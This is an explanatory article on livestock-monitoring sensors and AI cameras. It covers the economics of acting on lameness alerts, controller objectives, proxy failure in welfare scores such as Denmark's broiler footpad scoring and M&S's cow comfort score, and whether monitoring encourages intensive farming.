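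Unlike the pig model, a simulation of rumen boluses in dairy cows found higher returns in herds with poor health. Pfrombeck and colleagues estimated a net return of €23 to €119 per cow per year in those herds, compared with a range from a €33 loss to a €63 gain in herds with good health. The two models may differ because the pig sensors pay by stopping a problem from spreading, and there is less spread to prevent if many pigs are affected from the start, whereas the bolus identifies individual sick cows, which are more common in an unhealthy herd. The estimated return from boluses also depended heavily on assumptions about labour and excluded the money a farmer can make from detecting heat. According to the economist Henk Hogeveen in Dairy Global's *Sensor value and viability for dairy cows*, heat detection earns back its cost within a few years.

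Severe lameness is expensive too. *Sub-Optimal mobility and production* (2025), from the Irish farm advisory body Teagasc, reports milk losses of 321 kg for a cow with a mobility score of 3, 115 kg for a score of 2 and none for a score of 1. At an assumed price of 40 cents per kilogram, those losses come to about €128 and €46. Hudson and colleagues cite estimates of $120 to $300 per case that also include poorer fertility, treatment and early culling, but these come from studies more than a decade old and are probably too low now.

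### Does it pay to treat milder lameness?

A severely lame cow suffers more each day than a mildly lame one, but milder cases are more common and can last much longer. In *A new approach and insights on modelling the impact of production diseases*, Edwardes, van der Voort and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate which do more harm across a herd. They showed 23 animal-welfare experts pairs of imaginary cows that differed in signs such as appetite, gait and body condition, then used software to calculate from the experts' choices how much each sign reduced a cow's welfare. They matched those signs to a five-point mobility scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (severely lame), and combined the results with a simulation of how long cows in a typical Dutch herd spend at each score.

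| Worst score during the case | Experts' weight for that score | Average welfare impact per case (0–100) | Share of the herd's total impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 4 | 16% |
| 3 | 2.59 | 30 | 70% |
| 4 | 4.22 | 20 | 12% |
| 5 | 4.82 | 17 | 1% |

Cases that never got worse than a score of 3 accounted for about 87% of the total. Most of that came from cows that reached 3, which the scale describes as moderate impairment, so the result supports treating moderate lameness much more strongly than treating every slight limp.

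The weights are expert opinions, and the method assumes that two days at a given score are twice as bad as one. The simulated severe cases contribute little partly because they are short. On real farms, severely lame cows often go unnoticed for weeks, which would make their share of the suffering larger.

The same group's economic model suggests that treating mild cases can be profitable. Edwardes, van der Voort and Hogeveen, in *The economics of sensor-based management of dairy cow suboptimal mobility*, compared a simulated farm with and without lameness sensors in 80 scenarios, varying the sensors' accuracy and what the farmer did with the alerts. The sensors made money in 39 scenarios, and the best result was €6,360 a year, or €51 per cow. Treating mild cases earlier brought gains once the model ranked the alerts by priority, which suggests that much of the difficulty is the labour needed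 to handle a long list of alerts.

They advise farms with sensors to drop routine twice-yearly hoof trimming and send cows to the trimmer when the sensor flags them. That would save money and spare sound cows some handling. However, a cow that the sensor missed would no longer be certain to have her feet looked at twice a year. The cameras tested on British farms missed about half of all cows with severe lesions.

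There is other evidence that milder cases cost farms money. *Suboptimal mobility in spring calving, pasture-based dairy*, a thesis, concludes that these cases substantially affect production, reproduction and overall profit. It is less certain how much an early alert saves. *User-centric design of automatic lameness detection in dairy cattle*, another thesis, found that detection systems could pay but that two important numbers were unknown: how much early treatment reduces the losses, and how many years a system lasts.

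### When is an alert worth acting on?

Suppose that checking and treating a cow costs the farm *c*, that treating a truly lame cow earns it *B*, and that the cow has a probability *p* of being lame. The farm's expected gain from acting is:

expected gain = (p × B) − c

This is positive when *p* is greater than *c/B*, so a farm that considers only money should act on alerts above that probability. If someone also gives the cow's relief a value *W*, the expected gain becomes *p* × (*B* + *W*) − *c*, and the threshold falls:

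farm's threshold = c ÷ B

threshold that counts the cow's relief = c ÷ (B + W)

Suppose, using invented figures, that *c* is £15 and *B* and *W* are each £60. The farm's threshold is then 25%, or 12.5% if the cow's relief is counted. If 100 cows each have a 20% chance of being lame, the farm would spend £1,500 to earn £1,200. It does better financially by leaving them alone, so about 20 lame cows go untreated even though the detector has worked as designed. If their relief were counted, the benefit would be £2,400, well above the cost.

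The result depends on *B*, which varies between conditions and should include only what the farm gains by acting now. If the hoof trimmer is coming next month anyway, *B* is the milk saved in the meantime. In a herd where one cow in ten has a severe lesion, about 18% of the camera's alerts would be for such cows, which falls between the two thresholds in the example. If curing a severe lesion were worth £120 to the farm instead of £60, the farm's own threshold would fall to 12.5% and following up every alert would pay.

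Lowering the cost of a check can do as much to make acting worthwhile as raising the value of a cure. Suppose that £5 of the £15 is the cost of looking at the cow and the other £10 is treatment, which only truly lame cows need. Acting then pays the farm if *p* × (£60 − £10) exceeds £5, which means *p* must be above 10%. A quick look in the parlour may therefore be worthwhile when sending the cow to the trimmer is not.

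The threshold that is best for the animals is also above zero. *Ethical and practical trade-offs in AI- and sensor-based disease detection* (Roelofs and van Knegsel, 2026) lists unnecessary handling among the effects of false alerts. If catching and examining a cow causes her stress that we value at £3, the threshold in the original example rises from 12.5% to 15%.

*W* is the hardest part to put a figure on. Sentient Media's *What Is Animal Welfare Worth?* reports on economists' new framework for policymakers, who routinely value cleaner air and safer roads but have no reliable way to value animal welfare. A farmer who treats a cow because she is in pain, even at a small loss, already gives *W* some value. Retailers or governments could raise it by paying for welfare, though this creates other problems.

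### Problems that never reach the threshold

If finding and treating a problem costs the farm more (*c*) than treatment earns it (*B*), the farm loses money even when it is certain that the animal needs help, and a more accurate detector doesn't change that. Keel fractures, which are breaks in the ridge of a hen's breastbone, may be such a problem, because a hen is worth very little to the farm, especially near the end of her laying life. If finding and treating her cost £5 and earned the farm £1, the farm would lose £4 even if it were certain she had a fracture.

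Fast growth in broilers is a different problem because it also makes the birds profitable. It strains their legs and hearts, but the remedy is a slower-growing breed or a more restricted diet, and either means more days in the shed for the same amount of meat. A camera may help a farmer find and cull the worst-affected birds, which could shorten their suffering, but it doesn't give the farmer a financial reason to slow the growth of the others.

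Farmers hardly need a detector for boredom, since they can see when a pen is bare. Berckmans argues that frustration and stress use up energy that pigs could otherwise put into growth, so reducing them should bring the farm some return. That is plausible, but the return would have to exceed the cost of straw, toys or extra space. A pig that responds to boredom by lying still may use very little energy, so relieving its boredom may not free much for growth.

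Farmers' buying decisions probably widen the gap. Tuyttens and colleagues expect farmers who buy welfare sensors to prefer those for common, easily monitored problems that are "neither intrinsic to the production system nor very difficult to solve". They also cite evidence that farmers are more likely to adopt technology that detects welfare problems than technology that measures positive welfare.

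*Animal welfare and efficient farming* is more hopeful, citing conservationists who gave people a selfish reason to protect forests and wetlands by putting a price on their benefits. It argues that welfare will likewise become more than a luxury if its advocates show that it makes farming more efficient. This could work well where *B* is large but farmers underestimate it, as may be true of moderate lameness. It won't help where an accurate calculation gives a low *B*, and advocates who have relied on the financial argument would then have weakened their own case.

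### Turning the sensitivity down

Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch argue that adjustable detectors could let companies hide this conflict. Because users have some control over a system's sensitivity, a company can set it high for the diseases that cost it most and lower for the rest. They imagine an egg producer that finds it unprofitable to treat keel fractures. The company truthfully tells regulators and the public that it monitors for these fractures with a state-of-the-art system, but doesn't mention that it has set the sensitivity so low that it treats only the most severe cases.

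Low sensitivity would also make the flock look healthier. If 400 of 1,000 hens have fractures and there are no false alerts, a system with 80% sensitivity reports 320 of them. A system with 10% sensitivity reports 40, and the company could publish a fracture rate of 4%.

Detectors normally have adjustable thresholds, which AHDB recommends. *Lameness Detection in Dairy Cows* suggests tailoring systems to each farmer's preferences and to how severe lameness is on the farm. It is much harder to show that anyone has lowered a detector's sensitivity to avoid paying for treatment. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch give a hypothetical example and don't name a company that has done it.

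Avoiding too many false alarms is also a good reason to accept lower sensitivity. Developers have long struggled with this problem. Dominiak (2015) reviewed detection models for livestock and concluded that 20 years of work had not produced satisfactory performance. The most accurate models combined sensor readings with other information about the animals. Dominiak also recommended more research on ranking alerts, which could reduce alert fatigue without discarding less certain alerts.

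Comparing a farm's thresholds across welfare problems would reveal more about why it set them high than looking at any one threshold. A farm that wanted to avoid false alarms would have raised its thresholds most for the conditions its system detects badly. If the farm wanted to save money, the highest thresholds would be for the conditions that are least profitable to treat, including some that the system detects well.

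Developers can produce the same effect without meaning to mislead. *Lameness Detection in Dairy Cows* points out that most research has concentrated on severely lame cows and has often ignored mildly lame ones or counted them as sound. Software trained on such labels learns not to flag mildly lame cows, and a farmer who buys it may not know that anyone made this choice.

### Problems that every animal shares

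A system that compares each animal with the herd average can't detect a problem that all of them have. Suppose cows in a comfortable barn lie down for an average of 12 hours a day, while cows in a barn with hard stalls lie down for nine. If lying times vary by the same amount in both barns and follow a bell curve, an alert set at two standard deviations below the herd average will flag about 2.3% of the cows in each. In a herd of 1,000, that is 23 cows, and the farmer with the hard stalls would have no sign that the other 977 are uncomfortable.

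A monitoring system that flags animals that differ from "normal" can miss problems that are unprofitable to fix, even if nobody has calculated a threshold or changed a setting. Conditions that affect every animal usually come from the housing, diet or breed, which are expensive to change. The data used to define "normal" also come from farms that already use such housing, diets and breeds.

A better comparison would come from outside the herd. In *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?*, Dawkins proposes finding out what animals want by giving them choices. Broilers offered both bars and platforms to perch on spend much more time on the platforms, especially as they get heavier. Cows learn to switch on a rotating brush and will push open a heavy gate to reach one. A barn without brushes therefore lacks something cows will work for, even if their activity looks normal on a screen.

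An alert based on an outside standard may flag every animal in the building every day. If the remedy is to rebuild the stalls, checking the animals won't help, and a farmer who can't afford to rebuild has good reason to switch the alert off. The measure would be more useful to someone choosing a new barn.

### When software acts by itself

An automatic controller needs an objective, which is a quantity to make as large or as small as possible, and it may have limits that it must not cross. Its designers can leave welfare out, include it as a limit or add it to the objective as a cost. These invented figures for three ways of feeding broilers show how much the choice matters:

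| Feeding plan | Profit per bird | Lame birds | Profit per bird minus £3 for each lame bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | £1.00 | 10% | £0.70 |
| Medium growth | £0.95 | 6% | £0.77 |
| Slow growth | £0.85 | 2% | £0.79 |

A controller that maximises profit alone chooses fast growth. If lameness must not exceed 6%, it chooses medium growth and has no incentive to reduce lameness further. If every lame bird counts as a £3 loss, it chooses slow growth. A £1 loss per lame bird is too small to change its choice from fast growth.

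Barn climate controllers mostly keep temperature, humidity and gases within set ranges, which protects the animals from heat, cold and bad air. Pigs grow more slowly outside their comfortable temperature range, so a producer interested only in growth might choose similar limits. Welfare and profit would conflict mainly when keeping the barn comfortable costs more in fuel or electricity than the extra growth is worth.

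Systems that control feeding and growth can work without measuring welfare, as in Wathes's process-engineering scheme for broilers. The most automated farm that Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch describe is the X1, a shipping container in which the British company Better Origin rears insects. Its software controls feeding, growth and slaughter. According to Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch, the owner needs no knowledge of the animals, and the company's engineers can fix problems remotely.

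Berckmans wants PLF to measure and eventually regulate every use that an animal makes of its feed. In simplified form, his central equation is:

energy for meat, milk or eggs = energy in feed − energy for (basic body functions + immunity + temperature control + activity + mental stress)

Welfare enters this equation as a way to waste less feed. Preventing infections, chills and fights would help a controller maximise the left-hand side, and would also be good for the animals. But discouraging play would raise it too, because play uses energy. Berckmans himself calls walking and playing essential for pigs' health and welfare, so the controller would need a separate rule to protect these activities.

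Farms can't yet measure the mental component of an animal's heart rate. Berckmans describes an algorithm that divides a pig's heart rate into basic, physical and mental components. The mental component correlated at 0.68 with noradrenaline, a hormone released during stress, and could be used to identify the moment when researchers exposed the pigs to a stressful noise. However, the differences in the mental component before, during and after the noise were not statistically significant. Berckmans also says that nobody sells a heart-rate sensor robust and comfortable enough for continuous use on farm animals.

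Another experiment he describes shows how a controller could improve a measured behaviour without addressing its cause. Before weaning, researchers taught piglets that a certain sound meant a sweet reward. After weaning, they played the sound during aggressive encounters, and it interrupted 74.9% of the aggressive actions even though no reward followed. A controller could keep the number of fights low by playing the sound whenever a camera detected fighting. Fewer fights would mean fewer wounds, but the pigs might be fighting because they are crowded or short of feeding space, and the sound would not fix either problem. They might also stop responding to a sound that never brings a reward, or find it frustrating.

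Dawkins argues that designers must build good welfare into the decisions that smart systems make, as well as into their sensors. This work has barely begun in dairy farming, where the systems that Sani and colleagues reviewed left all decisions to people. Even a system with a suitable objective would need someone to maintain its settings. According to Berckmans, equipment companies sent experts to farms twenty years ago to help set the electronic climate controllers. Companies have since cut those jobs to save money, few people on farms understand the software, and barn climates are often worse than before. He sees the same risk with AI controllers. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch worry that company managers will set the permitted ranges from a distance, so a stockperson who sees hens panting in the heat might not have the authority to turn up the fans.

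## Do welfare scores stay valid when others reward them?

A welfare score can lose its validity once money or reputation depends on it, but on farms this is still mostly a prediction. No one appears to have documented a case of gaming an automated welfare score. The best long-running test is Denmark's scoring of chickens' feet at slaughter, which inspectors still do by eye. The birds' feet improved after the scoring began, but there is evidence that the official scores understate how bad the worst sores are.

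### How a reward can spoil a measure

In 1902, the French colonial government in Hanoi tried to reduce the city's rats by paying for dead ones, and later for rat tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, and some residents had begun to breed rats for the bounty. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses this story to introduce proxy failure. In the paper's terms, a regulator (the government) has a goal (fewer rats) that it can't easily observe, so it rewards agents (the residents) according to a proxy (tails). If a supermarket paid its dairy farms for good camera scores, the supermarket would be the regulator, the farms the agents, the scores the proxy and the cows' welfare the goal.

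According to John and colleagues, pressure towards proxy failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and they can raise it in ways that don't serve the goal. This pressure increases with the stakes. Proxy failure can also occur without cheating. If a supermarket dropped its lowest-scoring farms every year, the remaining farms would increasingly be those whose barns happened to suit the camera, even if no farmer had changed anything.

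The pressure doesn't always make a proxy fail. Some proxies have such a close causal link to the goal that the only practical way to improve them is to improve what they stand for. John and colleagues also note that proxies often fail only partly, so a proxy may remain useful after it has become less accurate.

### Stress hormones and the case for several measures

Browning and Veit (2023) argue in *Animal Welfare Science, Performance Metrics, and Proxy Failure* that proxy failure has already affected the study of animal welfare. The field began in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when many scientists still considered talk of animals' feelings unscientific. Its researchers wanted respect, so they favoured signs they could measure objectively, especially heart rate and stress hormones such as cortisol.

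In this account, the goal is to improve animals' lives, and the stress markers are the proxy. The agents are welfare scientists, people in the industry and policymakers. Browning and Veit treat all the social and economic pressures on farming, including shoppers' choices and public concern, as the regulator, rather than any single body. These pressures reward lower stress readings, so researchers test a change in housing by its effect on cortisol and make recommendations without much discussion of what the levels represent. Browning and Veit think this focus on stress markers is partly why the field neglected positive experiences for so long.

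This history explains how a narrow measure became dominant, but it doesn't show that the measure became less valid. Cortisol was never a good guide to pleasure, since it rises in play as well as in fear. To show that rewards made it a worse measure, someone would have to find that low cortisol once indicated good welfare more reliably than it does now.

In a reply to their commentators, John and colleagues call it a "closed" failure when a proxy gets worse because people pursue it, and an "open" failure when the proxy is poor for other reasons. Using a poor proxy more widely may still do some good, but relying more heavily on one that people already exploit tends to make things worse. The evidence on cortisol fits an open failure at least as well as a closed one, although John and colleagues treat it as closed, partly because a good reading can make people complacent.

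Browning and Veit's remedy is to use a small set of proxies that represent different aspects of welfare and together have a direct causal link to it. On a dairy farm, these might be camera scores for gait, the hoof trimmer's records of lesions, and a test of how close the cows let a stranger come. A farm could improve its gait scores by keeping lame cows away from the camera, but the trimmer would still find their lesions. If gait scores improved while lesions stayed just as common, that would be a reason to investigate.

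The main objection is what John and colleagues call the proxy treadmill. Agents find an easy way to raise a proxy, the regulator demands a higher score or adds another proxy, and the agents learn to exploit that too. When school grades inflate, for example, selectors look at extracurricular activities as well, and ambitious pupils take up more of them. Adding welfare measures might likewise just start another round. Browning and Veit doubt that the cycle would continue indefinitely, because a few carefully chosen proxies could track welfare well enough for the set to stop changing.

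John and colleagues accept that using several proxies can reduce the risk of failure or slow it down, but they caution that any system that ranks farms consistently in effect combines its measures into one number, which farms can then pursue. Whether the cycle of gaming and revising measures stops probably depends on how many cheap ways remain to improve each measure without helping the animals. There are few such ways to improve a record of foot lesions if an outsider examines every cow, but there may be many more for a behaviour score that software calculates from video.

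### Four ways a score can go wrong

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial mechanism needs an agent with its own goals.

Regressional failure comes from selecting on noise. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus a random error:

score = true welfare + error

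A farm with a very high score probably has good welfare, but measurement error has probably also raised its score. Suppose that true welfare and measurement error each follow a bell curve and each account for half of the variation in scores between farms. Farms that score 20 points above the mean will then, on average, have true welfare only 10 points above it. A supermarket that pays a bonus to its top-scoring farms will therefore overestimate how good they are, although the money will still tend to go to better farms. More measurements would shrink the error, but any remaining error would still inflate the top scores.

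Extremal failure happens when people push a measure beyond its tested range. Cows lie down longer in comfortable barns than in barns with hard stalls, so over that range more lying is a good sign. But cows also lie down longer when they become lame, as in the Italian herd described earlier. A scheme that rewarded ever longer lying times could therefore rate lame cows among the most comfortable.

Causal failure happens when someone changes the sign without changing its cause. Pigs in bare pens bite each other's tails, so bite wounds are a sign that something is wrong with the pen. If a farmer docks the tails, the pigs benefit from having fewer wounds, but they are no less bored, and a low wound count is now much weaker evidence about their surroundings. The Scottish Animal Welfare Commission's *Good Food Nation animal welfare indicators* suggests a measure that docking can't improve, noting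 that a farm's ability to rear pigs with full, unbitten tails may indicate a high-quality environment.

Adversarial failure includes deliberate gaming. Suppose a farm has 200 cows, 50 of them lame, and staff send 20 of the lame cows out of the parlour through a door with no camera. A perfectly accurate camera system would detect 30 lame cows among the other 180, so the farm's recorded lameness rate would fall from 25% to 17%. A farm could also send lame cows to slaughter shortly before an assessment, or lower its detector's sensitivity before publishing the results.

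The same act, such as tail docking, can belong to different categories. If a scheme paid for unbitten tails and farmers docked tails to collect the money, Manheim and Garrabrant would class the docking as a "cobra effect", a form of adversarial failure. The name comes from a supposed bounty on snakes in colonial India that led people to breed them.

### Chickens' feet in Denmark

Broilers get footpad sores when they stand on damp litter, where water and droppings produce ammonia that burns the skin. These sores were so common in Denmark that a 2001 change in the law made continuous monitoring compulsory, according to *Slagtekyllingers trædepuder* (2012), a report from the Danish food economics institute Fødevareøkonomisk Institut. Inspectors check a sample of birds from every chicken house, score the sores by severity and add up the scores.

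Poultry World's *Danish broiler sector offers opportunities and problems* describes an early version of the standard. Inspectors scored 100 feet, giving 0 points for a healthy foot, 1 for small spots and 2 for significant damage. A flock was allowed at most 80 points, which it could reach with 40 significantly damaged feet or 80 with small spots. Farms with poor results faced sanctions.

The number of birds a farm may keep can also depend on its welfare results. According to Fødevarestyrelsen, the Danish food authority, EU law sets a basic limit of 33 kg of live birds per square metre but allows up to 39 kg on farms that meet extra conditions, and in some cases 3 kg more. Danish law allows the full 42 kg only if inspections over the previous two years found no substantial or repeated welfare problems. A farm whose birds kept arriving at slaughter with bad feet could presumably lose that permission.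 In a house of 1,000 square metres, going from 39 to 42 kg adds three tonnes of chicken per flock, or about 8%.

Footpad scores improved in the first few years after Denmark introduced its action plan, according to The Poultry Site's 2013 summary of *Temporal changes and risk factors for foot-pad dermatitis in Danish broilers* (2013). Niels Kyvsgaard of the University of Copenhagen wrote the study with co-authors from the Danish poultry industry's advisory board. Denmark also cut its maximum stocking density from 45 to 40 kg in 2005, Poultry World reports. But the study found only a weak association between density and footpad scores, so that cut probably explains little of the improvement. Scores were worse in winter, on poor litter, and on straw than on wood shavings or peat. This fits the idea that the scoring led farmers to manage their litter better.

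A project report from Fødevarestyrelsen attributes the policy's success partly to its gradual introduction, which took account of farmers' finances and the solutions available to them, and to practical advice from people who worked closely with producers. In terms of proxy failure, farmers had an affordable way to improve the score that also served the goal. They could keep the litter dry, which is easier than disguising a sore on a dead bird's foot.

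The official scores still have a weakness in how they grade unhealthy feet. Two independent raters examined 1,599 feet that inspectors at a Danish slaughterhouse had also scored. The raters and inspectors found the same proportion of healthy feet, but the inspectors put far more feet in the middle category and fewer in the worst. The highest total for a single flock was 163 points from the raters and 107 from the inspectors.

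Such errors could decide whether a flock passes. Suppose 45 of 100 feet have severe sores and 10 have mild ones. On the scale Poultry World describes, the flock gets 100 points and fails. If an inspector records 25 of the severe sores as mild, the flock gets 75 points and passes.

None of this shows that anyone cheated. Under Danish guidance published by iu.dk (2025), inspectors still judge the feet by eye and are meant to cut into the pad in borderline cases, because a scab over a deep sore can look like dirt stuck to the skin. A hurried inspector could easily underestimate the damage. Average scores also differed between slaughterhouses in the 2013 study, which could be because their supplying farms differed or because some inspectors were stricter. If inspectors became more lenient after the rule came in, part of the early improvement in scores could have occurred without the feet getting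 healthier. A single comparison with independent raters can't show whether inspectors became more lenient.

A bigger limitation is that the footpad score covers so little of a bird's welfare. The European Food Safety Authority's *Welfare of broilers on farm* lists data from 18 studies that reported both footpad scores and stocking density, and the results vary. In one study, birds kept at 36 kg per square metre had no worse feet than birds at 30 kg. In another, the average score for birds of similar age rose from 0.08 at 23 kg to 0.70 at 36 kg. But density affects more than feet. The Scottish Animal Welfare Commission cites a British project in which experts rated the welfare of animals in different farming systems from 0 to 100. They gave broilers kept at 30 kg a score of 46.6 and those at 39 kg a score of 37.9.

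If good management can keep feet healthy in a crowded house, the footpad score won't measure the other harms of crowding. A rule that lets farms with good scores keep more birds could therefore improve the birds' feet while making other parts of their lives worse. In John and colleagues' terms, this would be an open failure, because the score was too narrow from the start.

The risk factors in the Danish study suggest another possible distortion. Flocks had worse feet if they gained weight slowly or were older at slaughter, so a farmer who cared only about the score might prefer to raise fast-growing birds and slaughter them young, even though fast growth harms them. However, slow growth in those flocks may have resulted from illness or wet litter, and there is no evidence that the rule led farmers to choose faster-growing birds.

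It is also uncertain how much footpad sores hurt. Lund, Nielsen and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of the Danish footpad lesion surveillance*, expect them to be painful but note that only studies of turkeys had reported a correlation with pain and lameness. For 25 years, Danish researchers have regularly monitored how well broilers walk. Comparing those results with the footpad scores would help show whether healthier feet were associated with better walking.

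### The Marks and Spencer comfort score

Marks and Spencer (M&S) announced the rollout of CattleEye's cameras to its 46 dairy farms in August 2026. Unlike the Danish footpad score, this system is automated and covers several aspects of welfare. According to DairyReporter's *M&S backs AI-powered herd monitoring as part of dairy welfare drive* (2026), the software combines mobility, lying time, feeding time and social interactions into a "cow comfort score". It also tracks body condition, a measure of how fat or thin a cow is, which DairyReporter describes as separate from the comfort score but FarmingUK seems to include in it.

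Neither article explains how much each component counts, and the weighting could hide a decline in welfare. Suppose the software gives equal weight to four components, each scored out of 100, and treats more lying as better. A herd that scores 60 for mobility, 70 for lying, 80 for feeding and 80 for social behaviour gets a comfort score of 72.5. If more cows then become lame, the mobility score might fall to 50 while the lying score rises to 85, because lame cows lie down for longer. With the other scores unchanged, the comfort score would rise to almost 74. CattleEye may have designed its software to avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check without the formula. Separate scores for each component would make such a change easy to see.

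Sillitoe (2026) reports in *AI innovation* that M&S says the algorithm performs to the same standard as trained welfare assessors. For mobility, that is close to what researchers found on British farms, where the camera did slightly worse than vets at detecting severe foot lesions. But a test of mobility scoring can't validate the whole comfort score. An assessor can grade a cow's gait in seconds but would have to watch her for much longer to judge how she rests and gets on with other cows. None of the three articles names a study or gives accuracy figures for lying time, social interactions or the combined score. The Scottish Animal Welfare Commission still lists automated assessment and indices that combine several data sources among its more aspirational measures.

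As far as public reports show, no payment or contract depends on the comfort score. FarmingUK reports that M&S has not said whether farmers will have to pay for the system. Independent vets will continue to check the cows in person, so M&S can compare the software's results with a separate measure.

The early uses are encouraging because they address causes of poor welfare. DairyReporter describes trial farms that changed cows' bedding after looking at their lying times, altered feeding schedules so that cows spent less time standing, and redesigned some stalls. But the articles include no figures on how the cows fared before and after the changes.

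Even without a formal rule, farmers may worry that a low score will affect their next contract, because M&S buys its milk directly from these farms and can see the scores. Sillitoe quotes CattleEye's chief executive, Terry Canning, as saying that M&S has "set a standard that the rest of the industry will be measured against". If retailers compete on such scores, they will also have a reason to prefer software that gives their farms good scores.

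Rewarding good scores could still help cows a great deal. In the British expert project, cutting lameness to 5% of dairy cows raised their welfare rating by 13 points, one of the largest changes in the study. The Scottish commission explains that a farm would need to improve its husbandry in several ways to get lameness that low, and that those improvements would have wider benefits. A reward for less lameness would therefore do the most good if farms had to earn it through better floors, stalls and foot care.

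### Has anyone gamed an automated score?

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that automated scores are hard to game, because few farms have had a reason to try. Egger-Danner, Klaas and colleagues noted in *Improving animal health and welfare by using sensor data in herd management* (2024) that quality schemes rarely used sensors to assess welfare. Gaming would also be hard to discover on a farm where the automated score was the only regular measurement. A cow that never walks under the camera cannot get a bad score, although a scheme could detect this by comparing the number of cows scored with the number in the herd.

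The understatement of sores in Denmark is documented, but it involved human inspectors and has no proven connection with the reward. A scheme that picks winners using an imperfect score will always select partly on random error. Claims that farms will hide lame cows, try to increase lying times or lower a detector's sensitivity to improve published results are predictions based on incentives.

### Breeding animals that show fewer signs

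Breeders could make a score less valid without any farm gaming it. Egger-Danner and colleagues describe research on breeding dairy cows using sensor data, including measures of fertility, resilience and rumination time. Vets' diagnoses and hoof trimmers' records are often scarce, and most health traits have low heritability, which is the share of the variation between animals that comes from inherited differences. Sensors, by contrast, collect data continuously. Estimates of the heritability of rumination time range from 0.14 to 0.45. The standard formula for the effect of selection is:

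change in the next generation = heritability × the parents' advantage over the average

If the chosen parents ruminate for 60 minutes a day more than average (or, for bulls, carry the genetic equivalent), their daughters should ruminate for about 8 to 27 minutes a day more than average.

Longer rumination doesn't necessarily mean better health, since diet and breed affect it too. A more serious worry is that breeding for better mobility scores could produce cows that hide pain. A cow's mobility score depends on the state of her feet and on how openly she limps. If both are heritable, selection for better scores will change both. Suppose that 80% of the inherited variation in scores comes from healthier feet and 20% from a tendency to hide pain, and that the two are independent. If breeding then improved the average score by ten points, eight would come from healthier feet and two from cows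 that limp less with the same sore foot. This is another case of selecting on error, but here the error is inherited, so it can build up over generations and make each one a little harder for both cameras and people to assess.

Egger-Danner and colleagues do not report that breeding for better mobility scores produces cows that hide lameness, and there appears to be no published evidence of this effect in any herd. Its size would depend on how strongly cows inherit the tendency to hide pain, which is uncertain. Breeders could look for the effect by comparing the daughters of different bulls. If a bull's daughters had better mobility scores than other cows but just as many painful lesions, he might be passing on a tendency to hide lameness. Such comparisons need consistent lesion records from many herds, and the International Committee for Animal Recording has already published an atlas with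 standard names for foot lesions.

Breeders who rely on sensors also need to know when the measurement changes. Companies usually keep their algorithms secret, and different brands can record very different rumination times for the same cow. If a software update added 20 minutes to every reading, cows measured after the update would appear better than those measured before it. Statistical models can correct for this, but only if the company tells breeders when it made the change.

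## Does monitoring lead to more intensive farming?

Monitoring probably makes large, intensive farms easier to run, but it is unclear how much of their growth it causes. The best evidence comes from milking robots. Norwegian dairy farms that installed one had about nine more cows afterward than researchers would have expected without it. There appears to be no comparable study of lameness cameras, collars or microphones, so the claim that these will make farming more intensive is largely a prediction.

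### How average welfare can fall while every farm improves

Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch argue that automated monitoring could leave the average chicken worse off, even if it improved life for the birds already in cages. Some companies keep broilers in cages stacked four tiers high, and workers have to climb to the top tier, breathing air full of ammonia, to look for sick, injured and dead chickens. Automated monitoring could take over much of this work, reduce deaths, and let companies hire fewer and less-trained workers. If it saved more money in cages than in barns or free-range systems, caged chicken would become relatively cheaper and gain market share. A larger share of broilers would then live in cages, which Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch consider the worst of these systems for them.

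This example uses invented welfare scores out of 100 for two systems:

| | Score in cages | Score in barns | Share of birds in cages | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 30 | 60 | 40% | 48 |
| With monitoring, same shares | 35 | 62 | 40% | 51.2 |
| With monitoring, more cages | 35 | 62 | 60% | 45.8 |

Monitoring raises the average welfare score by 3.2 points if market shares stay the same. But a bird in a cage scores 27 points less than a bird in a barn, so each percentage point of the market that moves from barns to cages lowers the average by 0.27 points. Monitoring therefore lowers the average overall only if cages gain more than about 12 percentage points of the market.

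Nobody seems to have measured whether monitoring shifts market share by nearly that much. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch note that manufacturers already advertise "high-tech poultry cages" with automated feeding, watering and egg collection. This advertising shows that manufacturers expect automation to sell, but not that automation is drawing production away from barns. The law also matters, since the EU limits how densely farms may stock animals and the United States has no such federal limit.

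Some tools might lead to less restrictive systems. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch mention location trackers that could let cattle graze instead of being tethered. A reliable warning of tail biting could also make farmers more willing to stop docking pigs' tails. The argument about cages is plausible for technology that replaces inspection in crowded buildings, but it doesn't necessarily apply to every sensor.

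### Barns designed around sensors

Farmers might also change an animal's surroundings to suit the equipment. Tuyttens and colleagues note that cameras detect animals more easily against a uniform background. Straw bales, platforms and varied lighting make a barn more interesting for the animals but harder for software to interpret. Monitoring one large group may also be cheaper than monitoring many small ones. Outdoor farms often lack power or an internet connection, and have a larger area to monitor.

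Tuyttens and colleagues think farmers will inevitably adapt housing to the technology, but they give no example of a farm that removed enrichment to give cameras a clearer view. The pressure to remove it should also weaken as software gets better at interpreting cluttered scenes.

Milking robots are a clearer example. Tuyttens and colleagues report that they encourage farms to keep cows indoors. A cow has to walk to the robot every time she is milked, which is harder to arrange if she is in a distant field. On the Norwegian farms that installed robots, concentrates (energy-rich feeds such as grain) rose from 42% to 47% of the cows' feed. This fits a move away from grazing, though the figure doesn't measure time outdoors.

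### The case for more control

In *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?*, Dawkins argues that closer control of the conditions inside a building can benefit both the animals and the farmer. Keeping broilers within recommended limits for temperature and humidity, especially in their first week, reduces deaths, lameness and sores on their legs and feet. A farm with ten houses may produce three million birds a year, so cutting mortality by one percentage point would save 30,000. Birds that grow at similar rates are also easier to sell, and fewer are too small to reach their food.

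Berckmans also argues that healthy, calm animals have more energy left for growth. If he and Dawkins are right, a farm could become more efficient because its animals are healthier.

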